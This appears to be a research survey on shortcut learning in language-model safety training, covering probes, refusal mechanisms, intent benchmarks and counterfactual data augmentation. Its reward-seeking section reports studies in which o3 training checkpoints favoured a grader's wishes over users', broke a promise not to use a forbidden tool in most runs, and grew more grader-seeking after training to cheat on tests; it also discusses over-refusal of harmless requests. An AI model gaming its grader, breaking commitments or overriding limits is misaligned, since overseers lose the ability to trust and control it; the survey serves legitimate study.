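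A more direct test used harmless rewrites of harmful prompts. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, the share of AdvBench rewrites that the Llama-3.1-8B probe correctly classified as harmless rose from 20.6% to 96.0%.

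Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned patterns of instruction. The flagged rewrites support this well because they kept the phrasing but removed the harm. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, since a probe that classifies most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would also get the paraphrases right. The probes also relied on individual words, flagging 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

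The language models may have represented harm even though the probes failed. The probes were themselves trained on outcome labels, with harmful and harmless prompts drawn from different collections with different styles. If a model's internal state contains both the phrasing and the harm, a probe can fit such labels without relying on harm alone. When the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. These were the original prompts, in which dangerous words would often have been enough to give the right answer, so the test doesn't fully establish that the models understood the prompts' purpose. But it makes it hard to attribute the probes' failure to the models.

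A plot of the internal states suggests one reason for the failure. Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites were close together along the directions in which the states varied most, so phrasing was a large and easy signal, and any signal for harm was smaller. If so, the experiment is more relevant to the question of intent, because the learner picked up phrasing from the labels when a better feature was probably available.

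Safeguard models, which are trained to screen the requests sent to another model, have a similar weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that they often rely too heavily on keywords that correlate with the training labels, and that they do much worse when the distribution of keywords shifts. Reducing this reliance did not make them robust unless the training also promoted the use of the intended features. That makes sense, because a classifier that can no longer use "blow up" may rely on "how do I" instead, or learn nothing useful.

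### Sentence patterns

Keywords are fairly easy to look for, but a model can also use a sentence's grammatical structure as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 model on about 21,600 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For instance, a place and its country appeared in sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", while a work and its genre appeared in a pattern broken up by dashes.

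The instruction-tuned models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly when the facts appeared in their usual sentence pattern. When the same facts appeared in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. Having seen the facts in training was therefore not enough, because the models also depended on the sentence pattern. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when key words were replaced with their opposites and the pattern was kept. But the pattern alone did not produce correct answers reliably, since accuracy was at most 24% with random words of the right grammatical type.

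The largest model did much better than the smallest on ordinary paraphrases (84% versus 53%), but not on patterns taken from another kind of fact.

The design exaggerates the problem somewhat. The sentences are deliberately vague, so "has a fundamental association with" could introduce a country or a genre. Apart from X itself, only the sentence pattern indicated which was wanted, so it was reasonable for a model to learn it. The experiment shows that models will tie a topic to a sentence pattern when the data allows it, but not that they prefer the pattern to a clear statement of what the user wants. Results for models without this special training were mixed. On a tweet sentiment task, using another task's patterns cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% either way.

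### Whether the training algorithm matters

Nearly all of these failures come from supervised training on target responses or class labels. If Lambert is right that preference training generalises far better than supervised fine-tuning, a different algorithm might avoid them.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two other algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse replies without building a separate reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single replies marked good or bad. The researchers planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In some datasets the good replies contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date, that the bad ones lacked. In others the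 good replies covered only a narrow range, such as arithmetic answers between 1 and 5. The researchers trained 162 models in total, using nine datasets and three sizes of Llama.

No algorithm did best on every task. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems at both 10% and 90% contamination. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the questions about a document, with accuracy of roughly 40 to 48%, compared with 30 to 34% for DPO and KTO. The researchers suspect that learning to reproduce a whole answer makes a model attend to the document, while preference training can exaggerate whatever distinguishes good replies from bad ones. All three algorithms mostly did badly on tasks with detailed instructions. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy in some settings, made little difference in others, and occasionally raised it.

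These results are evidence against a simple ranking of the algorithms, but they measure shortcuts rather indirectly. A model that has learned to put a needless date in every answer can still answer correctly, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

Murray and colleagues provide some evidence from a full training pipeline, because Ai2 released Tülu 3 at three stages: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The later stages strengthened some of the accidental habits and weakened others, and they found no way to predict which. The habits generally persisted. The habit of answering LaTeX problems with imaginary software remained even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which wrong answers received no reward. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions, which used the same fine-tuning data, all showed the habits clearly,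 though the smallest did so most consistently.

### Rewards and unrewarded traits

One advantage of training on rewards instead of target responses is that the model produces its own replies, so a developer doesn't have to supply examples that carry accidental patterns. But the model's replies have patterns too, and some of them will correlate with the reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a reply has some trait, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that reply. The change in the share of replies with the trait is then

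ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's replies are long, and a training step multiplies the probability of each long reply by 1.1 and of each short one by 0.9. If ω is this multiplier and s is 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one, the average of ω·s is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. The average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. The share of long replies rises by that amount, from 50% to 55%, whether or not the reward was meant to favour length.

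The researchers checked the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model as training went on, and the equation tracked the change closely. In principle, developers can therefore monitor an unrewarded trait during training if they have thought of it and can measure it.

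Shuieh and colleagues point to earlier work in which preference-trained models learned only to write longer replies. Length is the most familiar example of such a trait, and correcting for it leaves others that nobody has identified.

### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

A model under reinforcement learning can also learn about the grader, the process that scores its replies. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking is getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that. A reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming task only because a grader would probably catch it. It then does what the designers intended, but its choice depends on the grader and not on what the user wants.

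A model's replies can't show whether it puts the grader's wishes above the user's if both want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changes what a model believes each of them wants. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model gives the grader's wishes more weight than the users'.

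Both preferences have to be in the documents. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model whose goal was to serve users would also have changed its style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four coding tests. (The original model already favoured the grader.)

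They then applied it to four stages of the o3 training run that had no safety training. The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest stage to the latest, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uneven on the other two. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later models had absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient.

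Another experiment tested honesty, since code style is harmless. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It then turns out that the task can't be finished without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of o3 training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
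|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed its behavior little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model honest, but being told that the company's leaders wanted honesty did not. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a model will follow its developers' purpose, though it concerns intermediate versions of o3 and not the one OpenAI released.

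Training models to cheat on tests made them shift further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

Some theory addresses when training should favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the required variety against the initial frequency of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start only raises the required variety by a roughly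 fixed factor.

That is a problem for developers, because variety is also the obvious way to correct narrow habits like rejecting every question about an invention. But the evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is still limited. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the result for o3 may depend on something particular to OpenAI's training.

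## Do models recognise an intent and still act on the wording?

A model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon may have misread the question as being about explosives. Or it may have understood that the person wants to inflate something and refused anyway, because training tied refusal to the phrase "blow up". Refusal rates can't distinguish these two cases, but they need different remedies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains that a model with a degraded internal representation of harm needs more or better safety data. If the representation is intact but the model fails to use it, the fix has to target how the model uses it.

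A safe response can also reveal little about whether a model recognised the intent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise the goals of harmful requests. The models recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The paper also examined 200 of these models' harmless answers to requests in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and about half were evasions over language or failed attempts at an answer. A test that checks only for harmful content would count all 200 as successes.

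A test therefore has to measure whether a model recognises the intent separately from how it responds. It also needs prompts whose wording and intent call for different responses. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) makes a similar point about consequences. It rates each request on how risky it sounds and how dangerous the result would be. Only requests on which the two ratings disagree can show whether a model responds to the apparent risk or the actual danger.

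Researchers can create a mismatch for intent by keeping the intent and changing the wording, which tests consistency in Kunievsky and Evans's sense, or by keeping the task and changing the intent, which tests sensitivity.

### Keeping the intent and changing the wording

*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskCueBench, which covers 120 risky intents in eight categories, including intrusion on privacy, impersonation and sabotage. Each intent appears in four prompts that keep the requested action, its object and its goal the same. The prompts differ in whether they are abstract or set in a concrete context, such as a role, setting or constraint, and in whether they mention the risk explicitly.

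Each model receives every prompt twice. In one pass it must state the action, object, goal, context and answer format, and its statement is scored from 0 to 4, where 3 means it recovered the high-level intent. In the other pass it responds as an ordinary assistant. The main comparison, between the abstract and concrete versions of an intent, includes a pair only if the model scored at least 3 on both.

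With 25 models there were 3,000 such pairs, and in 2,335 of them the model recovered the intent both times. In those 2,335 pairs, adding context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points, raised unsafe cooperation (responses that advance the risky goal) by 10.7 points, and lowered a 0-to-4 safety score by 0.44. Across all 3,000 pairs, refusal fell by 16.4 points. The drop was therefore slightly larger in the pairs where the model recovered the intent, although it should have been smaller there if context had lowered refusal mainly by hiding the intent.

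A stricter threshold weakens this argument. When the researchers kept only the 766 pairs in which the model recovered the full description both times, the drop in the safety score halved to 0.22 and the drop in refusal shrank to 6.4 points. Neither drop was statistically conclusive after correction for multiple tests. Partial misunderstanding may explain some of the main result, though the 766 pairs may also come disproportionately from models that are less sensitive to context.

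Refusal fell by 70 points in Gemma 2 9B and by about 6 points in the DeepSeek and GLM families, and it hardly changed in Mistral or OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The models differed so much that the average drop of 17.5 points doesn't describe any of them well.

The labels are also noisy. Language models assigned them, and human annotators checked 400 records. The labels matched the human consensus 87.1% of the time on whether the model had recovered the intent, 77.3% on refusal, 76.5% on unsafe cooperation and only 40.4% on the exact safety score.

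A more basic problem is that answering the risky prompts, rather than refusing, isn't obviously wrong. Wang, Liang and colleagues worded these prompts as abstract evaluation requests to keep the benchmark safe to publish. One example asks whether a high-level request to obtain restricted records should count as risky, which a moderator could easily ask. The result for unsafe cooperation is more informative, because a general discussion of risk doesn't count towards it, but the evidence for it is weaker. A bootstrap analysis, which re-estimates the effect on many random resamples of the data, gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 23.8 points. After correction for multiple tests, the result narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (q = 0.060, against 0.05). A separate regression analysis found a much clearer effect.

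RiskCueBench is decent evidence that some models respond differently to different wordings of the same intent, even when they can state that intent. But stating an intent when asked is a fairly weak form of recognition, because a model may not work out the intent unless asked.

### Keeping the task and changing the intent

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task fixed within each of its 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version, which has plausible legitimate and harmful uses. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in each set matched in subject, level of detail and kind of help requested, and four people reviewed the results. A model should help fully with the benign version, limit its help with the dual-use one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one.

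A judge model marks each response as safe (S = 1) or unsafe (S = 0). For N sets, the researchers calculate two summaries:

Mean safety = (1/3N) × Σ (S_benign + S_dual + S_malicious)

Triplet safety = (1/N) × Σ (S_benign × S_dual × S_malicious)

The product is 1 only if all three responses are safe. One unsafe response lowers a set's triplet score from 1 to 0 but its mean score only to two-thirds, so triplet safety can never be higher than mean safety. The gap depends on how the failures are spread across sets. Suppose a model gives 30 unsafe responses across 100 sets, for a mean safety of 90%. If each failure is in a different set, triplet safety is 70%. If all the failures are in the same ten sets, it is 90%. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer sets.

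High triplet safety doesn't establish that a model is sensitive to intent, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also measure helpfulness from 0 to 1, scoring unsafe responses as 0. The 20 models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since there is often little a model can safely do for a malicious request. But the average was only 0.48 on the dual-use prompts, mostly because models gave unsafe answers rather than safe but unhelpful ones.

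Each set also contains four paraphrases of its dual-use prompt. On average, models responded safely to all five wordings in 53% of the sets and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the remaining 25%, they responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others. Some of that variation may be chance, because most of the models ran at their default temperature, where the same prompt can produce different responses. Still, the models were inconsistent on prompts meant to have the same meaning and ambiguity.

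The researchers also sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Leaving out the details apparently didn't make an answer safer. An abstract answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point, and it still serves whatever purpose the original request had. Reframing the task commits the model to a legitimate purpose, and the answer can then be specific. However, the models chose how to respond, and the requests that are easy to reframe may also be the less dangerous ones. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that reframing a given request would make the answer safer. (OpenAI's safe-completion training raises the same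 issue.)

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right strategy was an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted the original response as a failure to detect the risk. Otherwise they counted it as a failure to carry out a strategy the model could identify. Both kinds were common. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind, and the mix in other models had little to do with how often they were unsafe overall. Asking about the right strategy may itself prompt caution, so this method probably overstates how much the models recognised while they were answering.

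### Tests that one cue can solve

The malicious version of a prompt has to contain words that reveal the intent, and a model could respond correctly by reacting to those words without relating them to the task. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a study of models that receive a photograph with a request. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled, but asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. A correct judgement therefore requires both the scene and what the person wants to do.

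The researchers found image-based shortcuts in all five public benchmarks they examined. In one benchmark, 578 photographs each appeared with several requests, but each photograph's correct label stayed the same whatever the request, so a model could ignore the request and still do well.

They then built a control from 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. A rule that uses only the image can't tell the two requests apart, so it can do no better than chance. The researchers trained probes on the internal states of two models and measured how often a harmful case received a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With both the photograph and the text, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.94. When a plain grey image replaced every photograph, a probe reached 0.96. The control had ruled out the image shortcut but left a shortcut in the text, which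 remained even after the researchers dropped every pair containing a term from a list of 80 hazard words.

The next control ruled out both shortcuts. Each group of four cases combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the text gives both requests to act the same score, and a rule that uses only the image gives both cases with the hazardous scene the same score, so neither can rank the unsafe case first more than half the time. Probes with access to both text and image ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2.

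Even this result doesn't show that the models combine scene and intent. Adding one score for a hazardous scene to another for a request to act would also rank the unsafe case first. When the researchers processed the image and the text separately and gave a probe both internal states, it succeeded in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups, so most of the information didn't depend on the model relating the two. The study also measured only internal states, so a model might still have given a harmful answer even when the probe succeeded.

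In a text-only test, two prompts matched on one feature can still differ in others that reveal the right response. A better test would vary the task and the intent independently, so that a model couldn't work out the right response from the alarming words alone or from the words describing a purpose alone.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Asking a model about a request changes what the model is doing, so some researchers examine its internal state while it processes the request normally. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared that state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens after the user's words.

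Correctly refused harmful requests and correctly answered harmless ones formed two separate clusters, both at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt. At the end of the user's request, harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were closer to the harmless cluster, and harmful requests that it went on to answer were closer to the harmful one. At the end of the whole prompt, this reversed, and these requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The model seems to have represented harmfulness correctly and then made the wrong decision a few tokens later.

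Zhao and colleagues also considered whether the later position represents harmfulness too, and the model has simply misjudged it by then. To test this, they calculated a "harmfulness direction" from the earlier position and a "refusal direction" from the later one. Shifting the model's internal state along either direction made it refuse harmless requests. They then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful.

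Phrasing alone doesn't easily explain these results. Harmless requests that a model refuses presumably resemble harmful ones in wording, yet they still fell near the harmless cluster. The malicious-input probes described earlier are still a reason for caution, since they appeared to detect harm but had largely learned phrasing.

Harmfulness also differs from intent, since someone can ask for dangerous help with an innocent purpose. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies intent more directly, in everyday requests where a person wants either praise or a blunt evaluation. A probe trained on seven pairs of phrasings could identify the intent in a held-out eighth pair, while a classifier based on word counts could not. The probe was 99% accurate on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, and about as accurate on the instruction-tuned versions. The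 models therefore contained information about intent before they were trained on how to respond. The set of phrasings is small and the distinction is easy, so the result may not extend to hidden or ambiguous purposes.

Refusal seems to develop differently from a model's representation of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed both through training using the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and later training only reoriented it. The direction that controls refusal had very little in common with anything in the pretrained model (a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means identical). Removing that direction ended refusals on the test prompts but hardly changed the model's moral judgements.

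Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the internal state between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs to find which parts affected refusal. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, not on the broader moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. In a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did draw on broad moral content, so this separation may vary with how developers train a model.

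*SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a readable danger signal partway through the network but still ended in a harmful answer. The researchers could also reverse a refusal by changing a single later step in the computation. A probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use, and these failures are what we would expect if later layers ignored the danger signal.

### Missing knowledge and missing links

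*Safety for Whom?* allows a direct comparison of the two problems, because its researchers recorded nine models' responses to each harmful request and separately asked the models about the request. They counted a request as understood only if the model identified both the intended action and the resulting harm. The table covers five of the models and gives percentages of all the requests.

| Model | Understood, complied | Understood, refused | Not understood, complied | Not understood, refused |
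|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.9 | 72.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 33.0 | 13.9 | 43.6 | 9.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 64.5 | 21.7 |

Muse Spark and Gemini, the two commercial models, had understood about 62% of the requests they wrongly complied with, compared with 13% for VITA-1.5, a small open model. All seven open models most often complied without understanding the request. Better understanding therefore removes many failures, but in a larger share of those that remain, the model understood the request and still complied.

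These figures probably overstate how often models missed the intent. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified the intended action in 75% of requests but the harm in only 37%, so it often recognised what the person wanted to do without recognising, or accepting, that it would hurt anyone. Models were especially likely to call a request harmless when the only person at risk was the user, possibly because they treated the risk as the user's own choice and not because they failed to recognise it.

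Context can also weaken recognition in a capable model. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmful requests put Qwen3-8B in an internal state close to the one produced by other malicious requests. When the model also retrieved stored personal information about the user, its state moved towards the one produced by benign requests. The added context in RiskCueBench may similarly have made a request seem more legitimate, even though the model could still name the request's goal.

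So models mainly fail to recognise intent when they are small, when they handle the request's language badly, or when context disguises the purpose. When a capable model receives a plainly worded request, the larger problem seems to be that its knowledge of the intent doesn't guide its behaviour. One simple explanation is that a model trained on outcome labels can learn to refuse correctly by reacting to a phrase, without using what it knows about the intent.

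Training can strengthen the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models so that their internal signals for harmfulness and refusal rise together on harmful prompts and stay low on harmless ones. This made the models refuse harmful requests more reliably without a general increase in over-refusal. The method depends on the model's existing signal for harmfulness, and it helped least with requests that the model represented as benign.

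## Can contrasting examples isolate the intent?

Murray and colleagues weakened Tülu 3's tendency to reject true claims about inventions by adding questions of the same form with a different correct answer. Contrast pairs apply this idea to individual examples. Someone edits a copy of a training example just enough to make a different label correct, then adds the copy to the training data, producing what is called counterfactually augmented data.

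The editor doesn't need to know which shortcut the model would otherwise learn. An editor who changes only what matters to the label leaves everything else in place, including patterns nobody has noticed. Each of those patterns then appears equally often with both labels, so it can't predict either.

### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to rewrite positive and negative film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The text had to stay coherent, and workers were to make only necessary changes. They swapped adjectives, raised a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around a compliment to make it sarcastic. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Each rewrite took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

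A word-count classifier trained only on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Neither word expresses an opinion about the film, so the workers didn't change them. When the researchers trained the classifier on both originals and rewrites, these words stopped predicting the label.

Trained on 3,400 original reviews, this classifier got 85% of new original reviews right but only 54% of rewritten ones. Trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 rewrites, it got 84% of originals and 87% of rewritten reviews. BERT, a pretrained language model, did much better on rewritten reviews when trained only on originals, getting 86% right. Training on the mixed set raised that to 95% and lowered its accuracy on originals from 90% to 88.5%.

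That comparison favours the augmented data, since the test rewrites came from the same process as the training rewrites. The researchers also ran more informative tests on other sources, trying five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Classifiers trained on augmented data did better than those trained on the same quantity of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained about 4 to 5 points on each source, while one network without pretraining gained 17 points on Amazon. BERT may have had less to gain because its pretraining had already included much text in which the shortcuts didn't hold.

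BERT could distinguish the rewrites from the originals 77% of the time, so a model could in principle learn one rule for originals and another for rewrites. The gains on other sources suggest that this didn't happen much.

### What editing does to the linear model

The linear model from earlier shows why this works and when it doesn't. The label y is +1 or −1, and the robust feature x_r and the spurious feature x_s each have mean y and variance 1. Without any edits, least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/3.

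An ideal editor takes an example with label +1, lowers x_r by 2 so that its mean becomes −1, leaves x_s alone and changes the label to −1. Examples that start at −1 get the opposite treatment. In the combined data, x_r still has mean y. But x_s has mean y in the originals and −y in the edited copies, so its covariance with the label averages out to zero, and so does its covariance with x_r. The two equations become

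2w_r = 1

2w_s = 0

and the weights are (1/2, 0). The shortcut has disappeared from the rule although the editor never touched it. Accuracy is 84% whatever happens to the spurious correlation.

This result depends on the editor changing everything that should matter. Suppose the evidence of a request's purpose comes in two independent parts, such as the object the person asks about and the circumstances they describe. Let the first part, x₁, have mean 0.6y and the second, x₂, have mean 0.8y, each with variance 1. Their best combination, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, has mean y and variance 1, so together they are exactly as informative as x_r was.

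If the editor always changes the object and never the circumstances, the circumstances appear equally often with both labels, just as the spurious feature does, and least squares gives them a weight of zero too. The model then ignores real evidence of intent. Joshi and He call edits like these incomplete.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation gone | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
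| No edits | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits to both parts | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edits to the stronger part only | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Edits to the weaker part only | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Editing only the weaker part therefore does worse than no editing, unless the spurious correlation reverses or comes close to it.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a general condition for this. They measure a rule's error as its average squared distance from the ideal rule's predictions when the spurious correlation is gone. Let a be the squared length of the edited features' mean, on a scale where all the robust features together have 1. Joshi and He conclude that incomplete edits are worse than none if a is below about 0.767. However, their proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error after incomplete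 edits is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

compared with 1/6 without edits, and the threshold becomes exactly 1/2. The stronger part in the example has a = 0.64, which is between the two thresholds. Its error is 0.11, which is below 1/6, so editing it does help. The corrected condition also has a simpler meaning: augmentation hurts if the edits cover less than half of the robust signal, measured in this way.

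### A poor record on language inference

Film reviews may be an easy case, because a few opinion words express most of the sentiment. Natural language inference is harder. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for this task, but they tested transfer to other sources only for sentiment.

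Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether edited examples help more than the same number of ordinary ones. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited examples, on 8,300 unedited examples, or on only the 1,700 originals that workers had edited, and tested it on sentence pairs from ten other kinds of text. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary examples helped just as much. Because writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, they saw no obvious value in paying for edits.

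The edits did harm on one diagnostic test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a negation but leaves the meaning unchanged. Models trained with the edits did worse on the test than models trained on ordinary data, or even on the 1,700 originals alone.

Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the augmented set, which had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size. Minimal editing predictably reduces variety, since each copy repeats most of its original.

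Joshi and He tested whether incomplete edits were responsible. They sorted the language-inference edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or replacing phrases, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of one type. The table gives accuracy on three types of test edit.

| Training edits | Insertions | Word replacements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 69% |
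| Insertions | 79% | 68% | 55% |
| Word replacements | 69% | 80% | 66% |
| Phrase replacements | 76% | 77% | 67% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it on other types of edit, as the linear model predicts. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad and includes many other kinds of change. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on data from other sources rose.

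The 55% figure is somewhat uncertain because the negation test has only 80 examples. The damage also depended on the proportion of edits in the training data. When edits made up 10% of 7,000 training examples, the model trained on insertions matched the baseline on negations at 77%. In a similar experiment with yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. So training on one kind of edit can help with other kinds, but a developer can't rely on this.

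Collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. The language-inference edits helped on other sources only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, presumably because new ordinary examples kept introducing new features while the workers kept making the same kinds of edit. Better pretraining also removed the advantage. Training on edits instead of ordinary data raised BERT's accuracy on other sources from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

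The workers' habits also created a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise, and the edited data linked negation to contradiction even more strongly than the original data did. Accuracy fell from 63% to 56% on examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. An edit meant to change only the meaning must also change words, and the model can learn from those instead.

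### When the editor has to guess

An editor can also misjudge the situation behind a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) analyses this problem for a different kind of edit, which changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the label. In its example, a classifier judges whether product reviews are helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product shouldn't matter, so an editor rewrites each review as though the reviewer held the opposite opinion and keeps the label.

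Suppose that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, that each is equally likely to like or dislike the product, and that sarcastic reviewers who like it write in a neutral tone. A glowing review then has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward fan and a 10% chance of coming from a sarcastic critic, so the editor assumes a fan and writes a negative version. An editor who always makes this assumption never writes the neutral version that a sarcastic critic would have written if they had liked the product. If the original data also lacks neutral reviews with the same content, nothing in training makes the classifier treat them like the others.

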